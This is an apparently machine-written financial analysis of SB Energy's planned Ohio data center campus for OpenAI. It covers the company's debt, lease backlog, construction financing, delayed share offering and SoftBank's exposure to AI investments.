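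For the first nine months, the loss attributable to SB Energy's equity holders was $1.914 billion, including $1.203 billion for warrants and $593.6 million for paying staff in shares. Without those two items, the loss would have been about $117 million. The nine-month loss is smaller than the half-year loss partly because the warrants lost value over the summer. The two figures may also define the loss differently, since outside investors in individual solar projects often absorb some of the losses.

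SB Energy's ordinary business is therefore losing money at a manageable rate. Its debt is more of a concern:

| On 30 September 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash it can spend freely | $997 million |
| Restricted cash | $1.156 billion |
| Total debt | $4.6 billion |
| Debt due within a year | $1.2 billion |

Restricted cash is money that SB Energy must keep for a particular purpose, such as a loan payment or a construction bill. The company reports net debt of $2.471 billion, which is roughly its debt minus both restricted and unrestricted cash. Subtracting only the unrestricted cash gives about $3.6 billion.

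The debt due within a year also exceeds that free cash. Developers routinely replace short-term construction loans with longer ones, so this does not mean that SB Energy is about to run out of money. It plans to repay one group of loans, the $473 million Hickory Facilities, by borrowing from a new credit facility. But it needs lenders to keep lending even before it begins the Ohio buildings.

### What does the $439 billion backlog mean?

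SB Energy's backlog is about 2,000 times its 2025 revenue. About $430 billion of it is for data centers, and most of the rest is presumably for electricity sales. Spread over all the leased computing capacity and 20 years, the data center part comes to:

$430 billion ÷ 8.8 GW-IT ÷ 20 years ≈ $2.4 billion per GW-IT a year

Using the full $439 billion gives about $2.5 billion a year. Either way, the rent would repay the estimated $19.6 billion construction cost in about eight years, if SB Energy had no interest or running costs. The actual rent in a given year may differ because some leases may run for only 15 years and rents often rise over time.

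The backlog is rent that OpenAI will not owe until SB Energy builds the data centers. SB Energy must use that rent to repay lenders and operate the buildings, so only what is left would be profit. The backlog total depends on SB Energy's own assumptions about when it will finish and on OpenAI paying for two decades.

The timing is the main difficulty. Reuters Breakingviews, a financial commentary service, calculated that SB Energy expects only about a tenth of the data center backlog within six years, according to 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026). The company plans to spend nearly all the construction money over a similar period:

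Rent received: $430 billion × 0.10 ≈ $43 billion
Construction cost: $173 billion
Gap: about $130 billion

Interest and operating costs would widen the gap. The share offering and both NVIDIA deals would together provide only $8 billion to $10 billion, even if they raised as much as planned.

### How would construction loans fill the gap?

A developer usually puts in its own money first, then draws the construction loan in stages as an engineer working for the lender confirms progress. The lender takes a claim on the building, the lease and the future rent. Before lending, it typically wants to see a signed lease, permits, construction contracts and a credible supply of power. Interest builds up during construction, so developers often include it in the amount they borrow.

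Much of the risk disappears when the tenant moves in, so the developer can then repay the construction loan with a cheaper long-term loan or bonds, which it pays off from the rent. If the finished building is worth more than it cost, the developer can also borrow enough to recover some of its own money for the next building.

SB Energy appears to expect separate financing for each building, since its draft deal with Pike County ties payments to the financing of the first, third and fifth buildings. Suppose that lenders provided 80% of the cost of one building:

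Cost: $9.3 billion
Loan: about $7.4 billion
SB Energy's own share: about $1.9 billion

SB Energy's share of the cost of all 17 buildings would be about $31 billion. The $8 billion to $10 billion from the offering and NVIDIA would cover its share of four or five buildings if the company spent all of it in Ohio. It would need cash from the early buildings, or new investors, to finish the rest.

NVIDIA's guarantee should make lenders more willing to provide a large share of the money. At $19.6 billion per GW-IT, the nine buildings it covers would cost about $83 billion, less than the guarantee's $105 billion cap. Power and transmission costs also count toward the cap, but the guarantee could still protect lenders well after the leases begin.

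The interest rate could determine whether the project makes money. By the earlier estimate, each building would earn about $1.15 billion a year in rent. Repaying $7.4 billion in equal installments over 20 years would cost about $700 million a year at 7% interest and $870 million at 10%. At 15%, it would cost $1.18 billion, more than the rent.

Interest rates were high in the autumn of 2026. 金融界 reported that the yield on 10-year US government bonds had reached 5.34%, the highest since 2002, before falling to about 5% in late October. A bond due in 2031 from the cloud company CoreWeave yielded 15.76%. SB Energy should pay much less than CoreWeave for a loan secured on a building with NVIDIA's guarantee, but even a 10% interest rate would leave it little room for delays or cost overruns.

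Project Jupiter, another OpenAI project, is a closer comparison. Oracle is pursuing the 4.5-gigawatt data center campus in New Mexico with an $18 billion loan. By September, investors were reportedly trading that loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, a level that signals distress. Residents objected to the project's water use and air pollution, and the state land office refused to approve a gas pipeline. Lenders in Ohio face similar risks because the developer had not yet applied for the pipeline its gas plants need.

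SB Energy appears to have borrowed little for Ohio by the end of September. Its loans for all purposes, including its solar farms, totaled about half the estimated cost of one Ohio building.

### What does SoftBank itself stand behind?

NVIDIA's guarantee gives lenders little protection during construction, so they may ask SoftBank for a completion guarantee. This is a parent company's promise to finish a building or cover the costs if its subsidiary can't.

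SB Energy does not mention such a promise when describing its backers. In a filing passage quoted by Renaissance Capital, it describes SoftBank as a strategic investor and the customer at Cosmos, and NVIDIA as an investor and "residual value guarantor" in Ohio. Kirkland & Ellis, SB Energy's law firm on the Ohio leases, names SoftBank only as an investor.

These short descriptions do not rule out a SoftBank guarantee of a particular loan. US securities rules require SB Energy to disclose large transactions with its controlling shareholder, so any major guarantee should appear in its prospectus. The project named in the guarantee would also matter, because a promise to finish a building in Texas would not protect a lender in Ohio.

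A SoftBank guarantee would also be worth less in late 2026 than a year earlier. In September, SoftBank issued about $11.1 billion of foreign-currency bonds, mainly to pay for its investment in OpenAI. It had to offer 9.75% interest on the seven-and-a-half-year dollar bonds, according to 金融界. By 22 October, its shares had fallen by about half from their June peak, and the cost of insuring its debt against default had recently been near a four-year high.

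SoftBank could still give SB Energy more cash, as it did in January. If it borrowed $1.9 billion at 9.75% to cover SB Energy's share of one building, the interest would be about $180 million a year. SoftBank could afford that for a few buildings, but $31 billion for the whole campus would be a major burden alongside its other investments.

### The share offering

SB Energy filed confidentially for an initial public offering on 22 May 2026, according to Renaissance Capital's *SoftBank-backed power infrastructure developer SB Energy files* (2026). It made the filing public on 1 September. The company applied to list on Nasdaq under the symbol SBE, with J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Mizuho leading the sale. It also proposed to offer shares to small investors in the United Kingdom.

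The company did not set a price or a number of shares. The $5 billion to $7 billion target comes from press reports, and Renaissance Capital estimates the deal's size at $5 billion.

SB Energy intends to use the proceeds of the offering for "general corporate purposes", including construction, operating costs and possibly acquisitions, and its managers would have broad discretion over the spending. It has not promised to spend the money on the Ohio campus, although news reports have described the offering as a way to finance it. If the offering raises less than expected, SB Energy would fund committed projects and operating needs first.

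The banks had trouble finding enough buyers. SB Energy had hoped to sell the shares in September at a price that would value the company at $50 billion or more. Later that month, the New York Times reported that investors had resisted the valuation and that the sale had slipped to mid or late October, according to 卜. *SB에너지, IPO 착수...SEC 심사 마무리되면 로드쇼* (황, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that SB Energy would start its roadshow, the meetings to pitch the shares, after the Securities and Exchange Commission finished reviewing the filing. Investor resistance and the review could both have contributed to the delay.

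Other companies were also having difficulty with public offerings. *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (Goswami, 2026) found that the biggest AI investments were holding up while smaller deals were becoming fragile. The nuclear company Holtec shelved its offering indefinitely that month, citing uncertainty about data center construction. The Australian cloud company Firmus withdrew its offering in October.

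On 22 October, The Information reported that SB Energy was considering waiting until December or the following year. At the time of the report, bankers valued the company at about $60 billion, and potential buyers still objected. That valuation was about 216 times the company's annual revenue, estimated by doubling its revenue from the first half of 2026. The ratio looks absurdly high because it compares a price for future data centers with revenue from existing solar farms.

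A better test is whether the rent is worth enough more than the construction cost. Investors discount future money, because they could earn a return elsewhere while they wait and might never receive it. The following estimate spreads the construction cost over six years, assumes that the average lease starts four years from now, and ignores operating costs and taxes:

| Annual discount rate | Rent, in today's value | Construction, in today's value | Difference |
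|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $195 billion | $145 billion | $50 billion |
| 8% | $155 billion | $137 billion | $18 billion |
| 10% | $125 billion | $130 billion | −$5 billion |

The signed leases could justify a valuation of about $50 billion at a 6% rate, but at 10% they would be worth less than the buildings cost. SB Energy could be worth more if it signed new tenants or kept earning rent after the leases ended. But operating costs would reduce the value, and 6% is a low rate for a company that has never opened a data center. The investors' objections to a $60 billion valuation were reasonable.

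Axios (2026) wrote that SB Energy had little data center experience and was "awash in a sea of circular financing". Latitude Media compared it with Fermi America, a Texas data center developer that filed to go public in 2025 with no revenue or customers. SB Energy has revenue and customers, but OpenAI accounts for about 99% of its leased data center capacity.

Because of that dependence, investors who buy the shares would be betting heavily on OpenAI, which weakens one of the arguments for buying them. Samuel Kerr, an analyst at the financial news service Mergermarket, told Reuters that SB Energy lets investors benefit from the growth of AI without having to pick the winners.

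SB Energy responded to the doubts in September by holding an investor call with two executives from OpenAI, its tenant. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, and Sachin Katti, its head of infrastructure, discussed the Ohio project. They could explain why OpenAI wanted the capacity, but they couldn't show that SB Energy was able to build it. Some investors took the call as a sign that SB Energy knew it had a problem.

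The company's executives were also watching the planned offering of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which they expected in November. If Anthropic's shares did well, SB Energy could go ahead in December, a person familiar with the matter told The Information.

SB Energy updated its filing on 19 November, showing that it still intended to sell shares. By early December, it had not announced a price range or a date. A lower valuation might attract buyers, but it would leave SoftBank with a smaller share of the company. To raise $6 billion, SB Energy would have to sell 10% of itself at a valuation of $60 billion, or 20% at $30 billion.

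Until the offering goes ahead, SB Energy will not have the $6.5 billion to $8.5 billion it would bring in, including NVIDIA's private placement. It can keep clearing land and start on the first building, but the free cash it held in September would cover only about half of its share of that building's cost.

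## How does the campus fit SoftBank's other AI projects in the United States?

The Ohio campus is more than ten times the size of SoftBank's next-largest US data center project. Its only tenant is OpenAI, in which SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion. SoftBank therefore stands to gain or lose depending on how OpenAI performs, both as a shareholder and as the controlling owner of OpenAI's landlord.

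### What SoftBank is trying to become

Son wants SoftBank to be the world's leading "platform provider" for artificial superintelligence, which he describes in *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (2026) as AI that will "far surpass human intelligence". In June he told shareholders that he expected it within the next decade, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026).

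SoftBank sorts its AI investments into four groups: models, chips, infrastructure, and "physical AI", which mainly means robots. It presents the Ohio campus as the centerpiece of its infrastructure work, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

In August, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, explained how the groups support each other, according to AllMind's transcript, *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call*. He said more data centers let OpenAI and other companies improve their models faster. They also increase sales of chips based on designs from Arm, a British company that SoftBank controls.

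The campus fits well with SoftBank's other AI investments. OpenAI will use it, and NVIDIA often pairs its AI processors with general-purpose processors based on Arm's designs, which normally earn Arm royalties. But the promise to fill the buildings with NVIDIA systems probably excludes AI chips from Graphcore, which SoftBank also owns.

SoftBank might accept a modest profit on the campus itself because it would also gain through OpenAI and Arm. People who buy SB Energy's shares would not get those gains.

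### What SoftBank promised under Stargate

Son, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Oracle's Larry Ellison announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025. The partners intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI in the United States, including $100 billion right away. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations, and Son became chairman. The press reported at the time that SoftBank itself would contribute about $19 billion, so most of the money had to come from lenders and other investors.

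SoftBank played little part in the first site, in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe, a data center developer, put up the buildings, Oracle supplied the computers, and OpenAI began using them in 2025.

That September, the partners named five more sites, two of them SoftBank projects in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio. They said these two could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027. SB Energy still had no data center in operation when it updated its share-sale filing in November 2026. By then, nearly two years after the White House announcement, SoftBank had supported OpenAI far more by investing in it than by building data centers.

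### Does the Ohio campus count toward the $500 billion?

The campus comes out of the same partnership as Stargate, but most of the spending on it would fall outside Stargate's original four years.

In January 2026, SB Energy announced its partnership with OpenAI "as part of Stargate" and described the new investment as building on the $500 billion commitment. SoftBank's law firm, Morrison Foerster, calls Milam County "a Stargate site". The Ohio campus has a looser link to Stargate, because the January announcement did not mention it and OpenAI signed the Ohio leases seven months later.

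When the four years end in January 2029, SB Energy expects to have finished only about the first 800 megawatts of the Ohio campus.

If the whole campus counted toward Stargate's $500 billion target, it could meet that target alone, based on the earlier estimate of $480 billion to $570 billion including computers and power. Adding Son's $500 billion for Ohio to the $500 billion for Stargate would therefore count some spending twice.

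### The Texas campuses and the Lordstown factory

| Project | Computing capacity | User | Stage in late 2026 | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pike County, Ohio | 8,024 MW | OpenAI | Clearing and grading land | 2028 to 2032 |
| Milam County, Texas | 753 MW | OpenAI | Under construction | After Cosmos |
| Cosmos, Austin, Texas | 50 MW | A SoftBank affiliate | Under construction | Late 2026 |
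| Lordstown, Ohio | None (factory) | SoftBank and its partners | Converting a former car plant, as of late 2025 | 2026, by a 2025 estimate |

SB Energy's Milam County project is the best indication of whether the company can build the Ohio campus. It has about one and a half times the computing capacity of one Ohio building, and SB Energy plans to build new power generation for it, as it does in Ohio.

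OpenAI's lease in Milam County, Texas, is for 1.2 gigawatts, but SB Energy counts only 753 megawatts of computing capacity there. That is 63% of the total, compared with about 80% in Ohio. Cooling in the Texas heat could explain part of the difference. At Cosmos, 50 of 70 megawatts, or 71%, reach the computers. At that rate, the Milam County campus would need about 1,050 megawatts in total, and the other 150 may be spare capacity or room for a later expansion. SiliconANGLE puts the combined capacity of the two Texas campuses at 1.59 gigawatts when complete, which would also be consistent with plans to expand them.

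**Cosmos** is a former 3M office and laboratory site that had stood empty since 2019. An SB Energy company bought it on 20 March 2026, the day of the groundbreaking in Ohio. According to the share-sale filing quoted by Four Points News, a SoftBank affiliate has leased the data center for 15 years and will pay about $2.5 billion:

$2.5 billion ÷ 15 years ÷ 0.05 GW-IT ≈ $3.3 billion per GW-IT a year

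The average across all of SB Energy's data center leases is about $2.4 billion. Small sites usually cost more per megawatt, which may explain the higher rent. But SoftBank controls both the landlord and the tenant, so the rent is weak evidence of what an unrelated company would pay.

SB Energy financed Cosmos with its first high-yield notes, which are bonds issued by borrowers without an investment-grade rating. Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on the sale, called it SB Energy's largest project financing so far. A single building at the Ohio campus would have more than nine times the computing capacity of Cosmos.

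Pike County residents have good reason to trust SB Energy's filings over its public statements, because the company described its Cosmos site in Austin differently to the local press and to investors. Its spokesperson repeatedly suggested to Four Points News that the site was not a data center, and in August still called it a research and development center. That was partly true, since Graphcore has put its US engineering headquarters there. But at almost the same time, SB Energy was telling investors that Cosmos was one of its first two data centers.

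**Lordstown**, in northeastern Ohio, has a plant where General Motors made cars until 2019. SoftBank bought it from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn in 2025 for about $375 million. The Stargate partners first said SoftBank was building a new type of data center there. In November 2025, the press reported that SoftBank would instead spend up to $3 billion converting the plant into a factory for data center equipment. The later description fits Quartr's list of sites in SB Energy's data center business, which includes only Pike County and the two Texas campuses. Such a factory would be well suited to supply the 17 buildings at the PORTS campus, especially if SB Energy repeats one design.

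### SoftBank's other AI holdings

**OpenAI.** SoftBank had invested $54.6 billion by 30 September and valued its stake at $99.6 billion, according to 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November results. It paid another $10 billion on 1 October, which brought its ownership to about 13%. Counting the new shares at cost, the stake is worth:

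$99.6 billion + $10 billion = $109.6 billion

SoftBank left its valuation of OpenAI unchanged between March and September, while its own share price swung widely. If investors had become less willing to pay for AI companies by the autumn, that valuation may be too high.

**Chips.** Arm is worth much more to SoftBank than OpenAI is. Quartr's summary of the June shareholders' meeting valued it at more than ¥60 trillion (roughly $380 billion), though technology shares have fallen since. SoftBank also owns Graphcore and the processor company Ampere, and it reports them with Arm as one business, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). That business lost ¥322 billion (about $2 billion) from April to September, mainly because it spent more on research. Over the same period, SoftBank gained ¥1.06 trillion on its Intel shares.

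SoftBank agreed in 2025 to buy the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss-Swedish engineering company, for $5.4 billion. China blocked the purchase in early November 2026, according to Gulf Times' *Tech investor SoftBank Group logs $7bn quarterly net loss* (2026). SoftBank keeps the money it would have spent but loses the largest planned addition to its robotics business.

On 30 September, SoftBank completed its $3.1 billion purchase of DigitalBridge, a US firm that manages investments in data centers and cell towers. One company DigitalBridge backs, Vantage Data Centers, is developing a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas. The purchase gives SoftBank a second link to the companies that lease data centers to OpenAI, as well as an interest in companies that could compete with SB Energy for tenants.

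The Ohio campus also competes for SoftBank's money with projects outside the United States. Goto named a planned 5 GW data center in France as a highlight of the quarter that ended in June.

### SoftBank on several sides of one deal

SoftBank controls SB Energy, owns about 13% of OpenAI, and is the parent or an affiliate of the company due to run the gas plants. These interests can conflict, most obviously over rent.

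Suppose OpenAI persuaded SB Energy to cut its rent by $1 billion a year. SoftBank has not disclosed its share of SB Energy, so assume it is 80%. Ignoring taxes, SoftBank's part of the change would be:

Loss as owner of the landlord: 0.80 × $1 billion = $800 million
Gain as shareholder of the tenant: 0.13 × $1 billion = $130 million

SoftBank would normally want SB Energy to collect the full rent, but a crisis at OpenAI could change that. If OpenAI needed $10 billion in concessions to survive, SoftBank's net cost, using the same shares, would be $6.7 billion. That would be worth paying if it prevented even a 7% fall in the value of SoftBank's OpenAI stake.

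SB Energy's other shareholders would bear $2 billion of those concessions. Those who owned no OpenAI shares would gain only a tenant that was more likely to survive. NVIDIA could protect these shareholders by vetoing changes to the leases it guarantees, but it might agree to the changes because it also wants OpenAI to survive.

SoftBank's investments are also partly circular. OpenAI expects to pay the Ohio rent partly with money from investors, and SoftBank is one of the largest. In 2026 SoftBank invested $30 billion in OpenAI, 60 times the $500 million it invested in SB Energy in January. Some of the rent SB Energy receives could therefore come from SoftBank, though OpenAI also has revenue and other investors.

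### If OpenAI grows as planned

Most of SoftBank's gain would come from its OpenAI shares. If OpenAI doubled in value, SoftBank's stake would rise by about $110 billion. Bankers valued all of SB Energy at about $60 billion in October.

SB Energy would gain less, because its leases set the rent and OpenAI would not owe more if ChatGPT became more profitable. SB Energy would benefit mainly by borrowing more cheaply and signing new leases. If SB Energy's market value rose, OpenAI could also exercise more of its warrants, which would reduce SoftBank's share of SB Energy.

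The gas plants would run for long hours, but the SoftBank affiliate would earn only a fee for operating them.

OpenAI could end some of the Ohio leases if construction fell too far behind, even if its own business were doing well. SoftBank would then do well as OpenAI's shareholder while SB Energy struggled to repay its loans.

### If OpenAI falters

SoftBank would probably lose money on its OpenAI shares long before OpenAI missed a rent payment. If the shares fell by half, SoftBank would lose about $55 billion even if every lease continued.

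In August, SoftBank's second Vision Fund borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. Lenders on such loans can often demand more security or early repayment if the shares fall in value. SoftBank might then need cash at the same time as SB Energy.

The effect on SB Energy would depend on how far construction had progressed, because NVIDIA's guarantee gives unfinished buildings little protection. The risk would probably be greatest around 2029 or 2030, when SB Energy could have large loans on several buildings that were not yet ready for OpenAI.

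SoftBank would be the last to receive any money SB Energy recovered. NVIDIA's payments would go to the landlord companies, whose lenders normally have to be repaid before shareholders get anything. The guarantee also would not make up for SoftBank's losses on its OpenAI shares.

The gas plant operator should be the safest of the three, because it could sell power from finished plants into the PJM market, which is short of capacity. Plants not yet under construction would be much less secure, because the US and Japanese governments might see little reason to pay for them without the campus.

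OpenAI is more likely to scale back than to collapse. It could remain a strong company but decide it needs only half of the Ohio capacity. SoftBank's shares in OpenAI might then hold their value, or even rise if investors welcomed the lower spending, but SB Energy would lose much of its expected income.

### How much does SoftBank owe?

SoftBank measures its debt with the loan-to-value ratio, which is net debt divided by the value of its investments. On 30 September, the ratio was 15.9%. Net asset value, or investments minus net debt, was ¥59.8 trillion. Together the two figures give:

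Investments: ¥59.8 trillion ÷ (1 − 0.159) ≈ ¥71.1 trillion
Net debt: ¥71.1 trillion × 0.159 ≈ ¥11.3 trillion

At about 158 yen to the dollar, SoftBank had net debt of $71 billion against investments of $450 billion.

The ratio has improved since December 2025, when it was 20.6% and net asset value was about ¥31 trillion, according to AlphaSense's *SoftBank Group Corp. Earnings*. The same calculation puts net debt in December at about ¥8 trillion, which means net debt has since grown by around 40%. The ratio still fell because the value of SoftBank's investments rose even faster.

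SoftBank borrowed $30 billion in April and July under a short-term facility to pay for its OpenAI shares, and repaid it by 15 September. It raised much of the repayment from an $11.87 billion term loan, a $7.35 billion deal that used all of its Intel shares, and another $5 billion borrowed against Arm shares. The new financing gives SoftBank more time to repay but ties more of its funding to chip companies' share prices.

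SoftBank's interest and other finance costs for the half-year more than doubled from a year earlier, to ¥791 billion (about $5 billion). Its Japanese telecom business, its steadiest source of profit, earned ¥668 billion before tax in the same period.

SoftBank reported ¥5.0 trillion in cash and similar resources at the end of September, more than twice the June amount. It paid $10 billion of that to OpenAI the next day, leaving about ¥3.4 trillion. In August, Goto expected ¥1.5 trillion of bonds to come due over the following two years, so a cash shortage does not look imminent.

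S&P Global raised SoftBank's credit rating to BB+, one step below investment grade, in May 2024, before SoftBank had invested in OpenAI. The 9.75% interest on SoftBank's dollar bonds in September 2026 is a better guide to lenders' current view, and it suggests that they see substantial risk.

### Is SoftBank too dependent on AI?

In February 2026, the capital markets publication IFR calculated that OpenAI made up about 27% of SoftBank's net asset value. It warned that borrowing $10 billion or more for another investment could push SoftBank over its debt limit. SoftBank then invested $30 billion and stayed well within the limit, mostly because its other investments rose in value. OpenAI's share of net asset value is now about 29%.

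Analysts at the investment bank Macquarie warned in November that SoftBank's many AI investments had made it more sensitive to falling AI shares, Morningstar reported. They still expected AI's long-term growth and SoftBank's strong finances to support the company. Investors were skeptical even in June, when SoftBank's shares were near their peak and the market valued the company at ¥37 trillion, half its stated net asset value.

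SoftBank replies that it can control its debt even though it can't control share prices. In SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*, Goto promises to keep the loan-to-value ratio below 25% in normal times and 35% in exceptional ones, and to hold enough cash for two years of bond repayments. If the ratio rose too far, SoftBank could sell investments, borrow against particular assets or issue securities that count partly as equity.

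A rough calculation shows how much room SoftBank has. It includes the October payment to OpenAI and assumes no further borrowing or asset sales:

| What happens | Loan-to-value ratio |
|---|---|
| No change in values | 18% |
| OpenAI loses half its value | 20% |
| OpenAI loses half its value, and everything else falls 40% | 31% |
| OpenAI becomes worthless, and everything else falls 40% | 39% |

SoftBank could survive a severe setback at OpenAI alone without breaking its own rules. A general AI slump would be much more dangerous, and OpenAI is most likely to fail during one. Arm, OpenAI, SB Energy and DigitalBridge all depend on companies continuing to build data centers. In a slump, SoftBank would also have to sell its investments at low prices, because other AI investors would be selling too.

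SoftBank's net asset value fell from ¥72.3 trillion at the end of June to an estimated ¥58.3 trillion by the time it reported results in August. In November, technology shares fell worldwide after the US midterm elections, as investors worried about stricter AI regulation. Many winning candidates had promised to restrict new data centers, some through moratoriums. Such restrictions could delay SB Energy's buildings and reduce the value of SoftBank's other AI investments at the same time.

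Goto has become more cautious as the market has changed. In August, he called June's loan-to-value ratio of 13% "even too safe" and said, "We may need to invest more, probably." In November, he said it was not the time to invest aggressively. SB Energy may therefore find it harder to get more money from its parent just as it needs to start construction in Ohio.

SoftBank's debt ratio would also exclude most of the borrowing for the campus. Goto plans to finance data centers with nonrecourse loans, which lenders can collect only from the project, so SoftBank's risk would "in principle, be capped at its equity contribution". If lenders provided 80% of the estimated $157 billion for the Ohio buildings, SB Energy would owe about $126 billion, far more than SoftBank's net debt.

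Leaving those loans out is reasonable if SoftBank can walk away without repaying them. But lenders may require SoftBank to guarantee the project's completion, and the phrase "in principle" doesn't rule that out. Even without a contractual obligation to stay, SoftBank would find it hard to abandon its largest US project, with OpenAI as the tenant and two governments paying for the power plants.
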